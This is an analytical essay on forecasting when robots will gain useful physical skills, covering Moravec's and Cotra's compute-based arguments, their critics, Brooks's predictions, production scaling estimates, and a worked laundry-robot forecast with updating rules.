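Moravec's best evidence for the third premise was that robots hardly improved for decades while the computing power available to them stayed flat, then improved quickly when it rose. Computing got steadily cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories used the savings to buy more and smaller machines, so the computer available to a typical project stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, prices leveled off and speeds rose rapidly, reaching 1,000 MIPS by 2000.

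In 1980 a robot called the Stanford Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres, using a 1-MIPS mainframe and a map of a few dozen points. By the early 1990s robots with 10 MIPS were mapping corridors as they drove. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle, Navlab V, travelled from Washington, D.C., to San Diego. According to Moravec, it drove itself more than 95 per cent of the time using a 25-MIPS laptop, although the researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2000 his own program extracted about 100,000 distance measurements from about 20 pairs of pictures, as many as the Cart had used.

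This history is better evidence than a simple correlation between computing power and robot performance. For thirty years researchers gained knowledge while their computers became no more powerful, and if knowledge alone had been enough, robots should have improved throughout. But other things besides computers changed after 1990. Laser scanners became good enough to give a robot reliable distances across a whole room. In 1992 Moravec found programming tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps by a factor of a hundred, which helped as much as going from 10 to 1,000 MIPS.

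His examples also come from seeing and navigating, where computing matters most, so they provide little evidence about how well robots can use their hands. Even in driving, the last few per cent proved to be a separate problem. Three decades after Navlab V, robotaxis had vastly more computing power than its laptop but still worked only in limited areas.

### Hanson asks whose computer matters

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any AI researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec needed to show that the fastest available computer had also gotten no faster from 1960 to 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines,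 which had thousands of processors, before 1990.

Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, that McCarthy had taught generations of students they didn't need one, and that the Connection Machines were too awkward to get much use. He agreed that giving all the field's computers to 1 per cent of its laboratories would give each of them 100 times as much computing power, equal to about seven years of progress. But he guessed that the political fallout would cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the change would still be worthwhile, since those laboratories would each end up with ten times as much computing power as before.

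Moravec then used a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The researchers' computers need about twenty doublings in power, so they are fast enough in year 20. If ten researchers get the whole computer budget, each starts with 100 times the power, and the hardware is ready in year 14. Spending the saved salaries on computers too would gain about another year. But Moravec argued that many contributions depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could make the necessary discoveries in that time.

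He still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but his model now had a second input, the number of things people try. Hanson answered that this was only the start of a model. It didn't specify how many trials AI would take, how much each would cost or how the number of trials would grow with the number of researchers. Turning "soon after" into a date requires these quantities, which vary a great deal between fields. For example, a chess program can play thousands of games overnight, far more trials than a robot can complete if someone has to clean up each time it drops a glass.

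### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy tried to estimate what Moravec had left vague, the cost of finding the program. It forecasts transformative AI, which she defines as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra said she pictured a "virtual human" that could do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person. She believed such software would transform the economy if someone trained it then. Remote workers need only a keyboard and a screen, so the forecast did not cover robot dexterity.

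Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out her calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In outline, it goes as follows:

1. **Running the model.** The human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, so she allows ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. **Training it.** A neural network of that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters. Extrapolating from existing networks gives a training compute of 10³⁰, 10³³ or 10³⁶ FLOP. The figure depends on the horizon, meaning how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.
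3. **Better algorithms.** The training compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years.
4. **Falling prices.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the price halves every two and a half years.
5. **Rising budgets.** Someone spends a billion dollars on a training run by 2025, and the sum then doubles about every two years.

The middle figure, 10³³ FLOP, would have cost 10¹⁶ dollars in 2020, far more than all the money in the world. If the number of FLOP required and the price per FLOP both halve every two and a half years, each falls by a factor of 256 by 2040, and the total cost falls to about $150 billion. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040, so someone could afford the computation around then.

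Cotra gave most weight to these network-based figures but added three other estimates of training compute. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while a person grows up. Treating the genome as the thing to be learned gives about 10³³, and repeating evolution's search gives 10⁴¹. Combining all the estimates, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra (2020) warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux", and she told Filan that her estimates of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

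The horizon matters especially for robots, because training them over a longer one takes more time as well as more computing. Cotra noted that her model left out data and training environments, which could be bottlenecks. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, similarly conceded that it may be "prohibitively difficult" to give an AI enough attempts at the tasks that matter.

### Yudkowsky's objection

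In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects biological anchors altogether. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people don't know how brains compute or how the first human-level AI will. Without knowing either, he argues, people can't use one to predict the other.

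He also doubts that new ideas amount to a steady gain in efficiency. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers in 2006 could have matched the neural networks of 2021 by using the methods they had with 50 times the computing power. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006. He expected human-level AI to come from a method nobody had thought of yet, probably well before 2050.

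His essay unfairly uses Moravec as a warning by attributing to him a forecast of human-level AI in 2010. By Moravec's own account, he calculated for *Mind Children* that a $10,000 machine would have enough computing power to match a human brain by about 2020 or 2030, and he expected robots with human intelligence to become common some decades after 2010.

Karnofsky, whom Alexander quotes, replies that AI performance improves systematically as computing grows, and that if it had improved in the same way with power consumption, he would take a forecast based on watts seriously too. This answers the analogy fairly well, but it doesn't show that a brain's computing power is the right target.

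Chess gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, but modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks more important. Software looks more important if the aim is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms can't play that well on any realistic amount of hardware. Yudkowsky's point about 2006 is a comparison of this second kind.

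### What computing can still bound

Karnofsky's essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* offers a more modest defence. If people can afford as much computation as evolution used, a lack of computing is no longer a good reason to expect failure. The 10²⁴ FLOP of a human childhood is a rough lower bound on what might be enough, although a method more efficient than the brain could need less. The range between these amounts is enormous, but the cost of computing falls exponentially, so even a thousandfold difference moves the date by about a decade while the trends last.

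The upper bound is less reliable for robots because 10⁴¹ FLOP does not include the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. To rerun evolution on a computer, engineers would also have to simulate the wind, mud, food and predators that tested the animals.

Much of Cotra's picture has proved right for language and mathematics. By 2026 neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computing held conversations, wrote software and solved open problems in mathematics. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing the growth in spending and the importance of scale. Her median of 2052 now looks much too late, and he traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model, had expected more computing and better algorithms to give a combined gain of about 3.6-fold a year. The actual gain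 was about 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved far faster than expected. Over five years, the faster rate compounds to a 140,000-fold gain instead of a 600-fold one. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one study of image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is too lenient on the method. It says that Yudkowsky's hunch about the date was better than Cotra's calculation, and that some of the speed-up came from letting models do more computing while they answer a question, which her model didn't include. Both points are fair, but the extra computing was still a new way of turning computing into results, and developers still had to buy it. Cotra's account of what would drive progress held up much better than the date she predicted.

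### Why the same argument did worse for robots

The success with language and the delay in robotics are compatible if computing is one of several things a machine needs. As a simplification, suppose that none of them can replace another. Then

date of a skill = the latest of the dates when computing, training data, a suitable body and a workable method become available

A forecast based on computing power estimates when robots will have enough of it to match the autonomy of animals. The forecast is right about when they will achieve that autonomy if computing power is the last requirement to be met, and otherwise it is too early.

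Language models had most of what they needed before they had enough computing power, so developers could use additional computing as soon as they bought it. People had already written the training text, the models' output needed no body, and a computer could score each predicted word immediately. In mathematics, software can check many proofs, so a model can make millions of attempts without anyone reading them.

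Robot builders had enough on-board computing for many tasks before they had the other things those tasks required. They had too few recorded movements, their grippers didn't fit inside sleeves, and every real-world attempt took time and could break something. In their conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about which limit matters most. Cotra thinks humanoids are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, while Lee stresses hands, energy use and the cost of repairs. Either explanation could be true even if robots' on-board computers were fast enough.

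The inputs can replace one another to some extent, since a simulator uses computing to produce training data and a good camera can make up for missing touch sensors, so more computing may help robots gain some skills sooner. The record counts heavily against Moravec's version of the argument, which concerns the speed of the robot's own computer. It counts much less against Cotra's, which concerns training, because robot models have typically trained with about 1 per cent as much computing as the largest AI models. Nobody has yet trained a robot model with as much computing as the largest language models and data varied enough to make use of it.

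## Forecasting robots from tasks, data and production

The last obstacle for a robot may be computing power, data, its body or a method, depending on the task. Wiring a house requires better hands than folding a towel, and crossing a warehouse requires none. Robots could acquire different skills decades apart, so forecasting each task separately makes more sense than giving a single date for "capable robots".

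### What to specify

Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90 per cent reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. But reliability could be measured per garment or per load. A robot that succeeds with 90 per cent of garments gets through a load of 30 without a failure only 4 per cent of the time. To finish 90 per cent of loads without a failure, it can fail on only about one garment in 285. A useful forecast therefore defines what counts as an attempt and specifies where the robot works, how fast it works, how often it succeeds, what is new to it and what help people may give.

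A forecast also needs separate dates for a demonstration, dependable use and wide use. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad predictions by assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change run at the same speed. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars there.

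Brooks thinks software usually takes 20 years or more to spread and hardware takes longer. Some hardware spreads faster than that. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that production of the small drones that pilots steer by video in Ukraine grew from artisan workshops to over two million a year during the war. But unlike household robots, those drones had human pilots and buyers who expected to lose them.

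### A household's laundry

A forecast for laundry could use these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Fold and stack a load of 30 dry items, such as T-shirts, towels and trousers, well enough to satisfy the owner |
| Place | Ordinary homes that the developer has neither seen nor prepared |
| Speed | Three hours a load, roughly ten times as long as a person takes |
| Reliability | At least 95 loads out of 100 |
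| Transfer | No training on the household's own clothes or rooms |
| Permitted help | Someone brings the basket; nobody steers or rescues the robot, even remotely |

The speed limit follows Rivière and Denain, who also allow a robot to take up to ten times as long as a person. The demonstration date is when outside observers first see a robot meet all these conditions. Dependable use begins when people can buy or rent a robot that folds three loads a week and at least half of the owners need no help for six months. Wide use means that one in ten American households has such a robot, or about 13 million robots in total.

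The best starting point is Sunday's claim that its robot folded 99.1 per cent of garments in unfamiliar homes. If failures are independent, that robot would finish 76 per cent of 30-item loads. Reaching 95 per cent means cutting the failure rate per garment from 0.9 to 0.17 per cent, which takes about 2.4 halvings. Six months of dependable use covers 78 loads, or 2,340 garments, so the failure rate has to fall to about 0.03 per cent, which takes 4.9 halvings from the original 0.9 per cent.

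Nobody has published a long enough record to show how quickly failure rates halve, so the table uses assumed halving times of six months and one year, counting from December 2026. Its estimates for wide use start from assumed sales of 500,000 robots to American households in the first full year after dependable models appear. Sales then double each year in the faster case and grow by 50% each year in the slower one.

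| Milestone | Failures halve every six months | Failures halve every year |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Dependable use | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Wide use | 2034 | 2038 |

These dates depend on the assumptions behind them. The failure rate could stop falling because the gripper cannot handle some garments, and a forecaster who gives that a one-in-four chance should give dependable use no more than a 75 per cent chance by any date in the table. But failures cluster in difficult homes, so half of the owners could go six months without help before the average robot is that reliable. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites the head of one humanoid company as saying that humanoids will be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. Even the faster column implies much slower progress than that.

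### Leading indicators

Training compute and robot data usually change before a robot's behaviour does, so they are the earliest signs of new demonstrations. Success in places a robot was not trained in and the time between human interventions change later, but they are better indicators of dependable use. Widespread use depends most on cost.

| Indicator | What it helps to predict | How it can mislead |
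|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen places | Whether a skill will work for ordinary customers | The developer may choose easy homes or train for the exact chores in the test |
| Hours between human interventions | Whether owners can leave the robot alone, and how many staff a fleet needs | Companies may leave out remote help, and an average hides bad days |
| Robot data collected | How capable the next models will be | A thousand hours of the same towel add little |
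| Cost per hour worked | Which businesses and households will buy | An hour of slow work is worth less than an hour of a person's |
| Training compute | How broad a model's skills might become | Much of it may belong to a language model inside the system, and it can't widen a robot's reach or narrow its gripper |

Robotaxis can need far more human help at some times than they do on average. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm what they should do at a traffic light that has gone dark. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened lights across large parts of San Francisco. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money. That seems right, but a company also needs enough staff for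 the worst hour, when many cars need help at once.

A robot's cost per hour depends heavily on how much work there is for it to do. The humanoid maker 1X sells its Neo robot for $20,000. If one lasts three years and works two hours a day, its purchase price comes to about $9 an hour, before repairs and electricity. If it is five times slower than a person, the work a person does in an hour costs about $46. At 20 hours a day, the same robot would do that work for under $5. Households may still prefer the robot to doing chores themselves, but falling prices will probably bring robots into warehouses well before homes.

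### Rintamaki's "one nine"

Jacob Rintamaki wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots might handle objects at human speed with 90 per cent "general-purpose reliability in the real world by the end of 2026". "One nine" is engineers' shorthand for 90 per cent. He called the claim very provocative because robots were neither that fast nor that reliable and the available tests were primitive.

His main reason was that developers could improve robots by several means at once, including simulation, internet video, recordings of people at work, teleoperation and more computing while the robot runs. For example, 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought such amounts could grow more than a hundredfold within the year.

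With less than four weeks left, the forecast looks wrong. In September, Figure's robot had a success rate of only 56 per cent on its three household chores, with up to three minutes allowed for each towel. Sunday's robot passed 90 per cent on garments, and Generalist's did so on a few chosen tasks, but robots haven't reached 90 per cent on jobs in general, which was the bold part of the forecast.

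Rintamaki was more accurate about data. Generalist alone has collected over half a million hours, far more than a hundred times what 1X used. But someone could have predicted that growth exactly and still been wrong about what robots would do with the data. Rintamaki also said only that robots "could" reach this level. The forecast would have been much easier to learn from if he had included a probability and a list of tasks.

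### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He updated the scores in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| What Brooks predicted | Dates he gave in 2018 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands "generally available" | No earlier than 2030; by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
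| A robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration; he thinks the product dates are in danger |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Scored as correct 18 months early |
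| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to just inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployed no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; deployment date scored as correct early |

Brooks's record is good. Many people thought he was a pessimist in 2018, and he admits that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is equally correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. His scores therefore show that the optimists were wrong, but not that he knew when the robots would come. His prediction about hands is more informative because it gives both an earliest and a latest date.

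His newest prediction about robots is harder to score. He expects "deployable dexterity" to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but adds that it may improve a lot and still be pathetic. A specific test, such as whether a robot can light a match as quickly as a person does, would show whether he was right.

He supports the prediction with a list of things humanoids can't do, part of which is now out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids ran for minutes rather than hours and could not recharge themselves, but Atlas and Figure 03 run for hours and can restore their own power. His points about hands and about physically supporting frail people hold up much better.

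### What AI researchers expected

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do various tasks. About 250 of them gave estimates for each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. The estimates are therefore close to demonstration dates and do not cover when anyone could buy the machine.

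The combined forecast gave robots at least an even chance of doing each of three tasks by 2033: folding laundry, assembling Lego from instructions, and beating people in a five-kilometre city race on two legs. For a harder job, to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", the even-chance date was 2040, 17 years after the forecast. Robots now look likely to master laundry well before its forecast date, since they already fold most garments in unfamiliar homes.

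The same researchers expected AI to need 17 years to wire a house and 22 to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. By 2026 AI models were solving open problems in mathematics, and no robot was close to wiring a house. The researchers had the order wrong, which is a reason to doubt that expertise in AI helps much in comparing physical tasks with intellectual ones.

The answers also depend on the wording. Some people gave the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers later moved their forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in a similar 2016 survey further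 into the future. Forecasts in surveys can therefore move later even while AI advances quickly.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

In 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus, which combines predictions from its users, ran a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. On 5 December 2026 its forecasters expected general-purpose robots to build a small house on their own by August 2032. They also gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2031, an organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing.

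Only 16 people had answered the question about the house, and 31 the one about the project. The date for the house is eight years earlier than the AI researchers' date for wiring one, though wiring is only part of the job. Nineteen people had answered Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, and in June 2026 their estimate was August 2030. When Rivière and Denain reviewed the computer-building task in February 2026, no robot had attempted all of it.

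A larger group of 112 forecasters put the probability that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 at 74 per cent in July 2026, up from 45 per cent the previous October (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). But the outcome doesn't depend on how reliably the robot does the tasks it learns, and some humanoids already cost less than $20,000. Of all these questions, the closest to a forecast of dependable use is the one about a "reliable and general household robot", which Metaculus forecasters in October 2025 expected in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038.

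### How fast factories could make robots

Even a perfect laundry robot would be rare at first, because companies would need factories and parts to build more of them. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind companies made in 2025 and how fast output was growing. They then ask what would happen if robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubled every | Yearly rate by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand |
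|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from historical growth rates alone |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

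The production trend for humanoids is the least reliable. Output is easy to double when it starts at a few hundred machines, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. If output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Four-legged robots are a better guide because people buy them for inspection and security work.

Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production growth. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it, an acceleration by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4, and these two figures are roughly the ends of the range they use. Production of four-legged robots already grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-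 to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months.

Some cases fall outside the range. American output of synthetic rubber went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine sped up worldwide drone production by a factor of only about 1.2. Governments at war can order car factories to make tanks. Companies would have a very strong reason to expand production of a robot that could replace a worker, but they could not take over other companies' factories to do it.

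At the historical rates, humanoid production could reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower this estimate after looking at parts and factories. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if nobody else bought any. The supply of cameras and batteries is far from limiting production.

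Existing expansion plans could quadruple the supply of reducers by 2030, and a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Better hands would use up some of this increase because they need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Production of the robots best suited to fine work may therefore grow the slowest.

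Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. These estimates assume human managers and workers, with no help from the robots.

Bank of America expects much slower growth without such a surge. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank projects 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, so output would nearly double each year. Costs should fall as output grows. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts today's humanoids at about $100,000 each and assumes that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar energy. At that rate, the growth from 16,000 a year to 1.2 million, just over six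 doublings, would cut the cost to about $25,000.

### Would advanced AI remove the delay?

All these dates could be far too late if AI systems take over robotics research. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research on AI. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup.

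Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robotics won't speed up as much as AI research, because a new language model can be tested entirely inside a computer, while a new robot needs physical trials. Today's robot hands would also limit what better software could do. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 and the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered design, can carry 4. New touch sensors and artificial muscles need new materials, and simulation is a poor way to find out whether a sensor will survive a month of hard use.

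A reader of that article made the strong objection that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so a truly advanced AI should be able to do so too, without any special research on robot training. Forecasters can therefore test a robot by having a person steer it. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough, and better control could bring the skill suddenly. If even a skilled operator fails, as one would with a gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve, the job requires a better robot first. The test may underrate some robots, because operators have trouble feeling what the robot touches.

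Amelia Michael explains that progress in general AI models has so far done little for robots because the small vision-language models inside many robot models already identify objects and interpret commands well enough. Replacing them with better ones hardly improves the robots' movements. But she thinks a sufficiently capable model might control robots directly, build simulations accurate enough to replace most real practice, or infer people's movements from existing video. Any of these could bypass the slow collection of robot data, and forecasts that extrapolate from that data would then predict dates that are too late.

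Michael is cautious about how likely this is. Coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't dramatically sped up robotics, which she takes as possible evidence that collecting more real-world data is unavoidable. She also thinks robots might become very capable through current methods before general models change anything.

The disagreement is partly about how many physical trials a better researcher would need. Suppose each version of a new robot hand takes a year: four months of design, three of manufacturing and five of testing. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, a version still takes 8.4 months, so progress is only 1.4 times as fast. If good predictions also halve the number of versions needed, progress is nearly three times as fast. Some evidence suggests that AI can choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude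 Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on a set of AI research tasks. Those experiments ran on computers, though, and nobody has shown the same gain with robot hands.

AI could also raise physical output before robots become dexterous. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots replace those workers in fully autonomous factories, and finally machines build things atom by atom. In the first phase people supply the dexterity, so AI could help them build robot factories and make reducers. This weakens the argument that clumsy robots will hold back production. AI direction does less to shorten the time it takes for concrete to set or for a gear to wear out in a durability test.

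A large speed-up therefore seems likely for skills that existing robots can perform under remote control, and a smaller one for skills that need new hands. This is a reason to move the laundry forecast's dates for demonstration and dependable use earlier, and to move its date for wide use less.

### Updating on news

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that dependable laundry robots, as defined above, will be on sale by the end of 2030. To update that figure after a piece of news, the forecaster estimates how many times more likely the news would be if the robots were going to meet that date than if they weren't, then multiplies the odds, which start at 40 to 60, by that ratio. The ratios below are judgements.

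| News | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A robot chip with twice the computing speed | 1.05 | 41% |
| An edited video of a robot folding a full load in a home | 1.2 | 44% |
| Outside observers count at least 95 successes in 100 loads, in 30 unfamiliar homes | 4 | 73% |
| Fifty robots work for a year in ordinary homes, and most need no help | 15 | 91% |

A faster chip is little evidence that robots will soon fold laundry, because chip makers will release one whether or not robots can do it. It would be stronger evidence if developers already had a large model that folded well but ran too slowly on a robot, and the new chip could read from memory fast enough to remove the delay.

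A video of a robot doing a task shows little more than that success is possible, because the video's makers may have filmed many attempts. It is more informative if the robot does something new, such as turning a sleeve the right way out, because it then shows that the gripper doesn't make the task impossible.

A year of unsupervised work is much stronger evidence, but one robot isn't enough. At three loads a week, it folds 156 loads in a year. Even if it never fails, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.9 per cent, about twice what the definition of dependable use allows. Fifty robots would fold 7,800 loads, which is more than enough. The robots also have to work in homes, because a year of folding identical towels in a commercial laundry would mostly be evidence that robots can work in other commercial laundries.

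A lack of demonstrations is also evidence. Brooks scored his prediction about elderly care early because eight of the ten years had passed without a solid demonstration of even one of the tasks. If no robot has passed the laundry test by the end of 2029, failures will have been falling more slowly than was assumed even in the slower column, and the later dates should be pushed back too.
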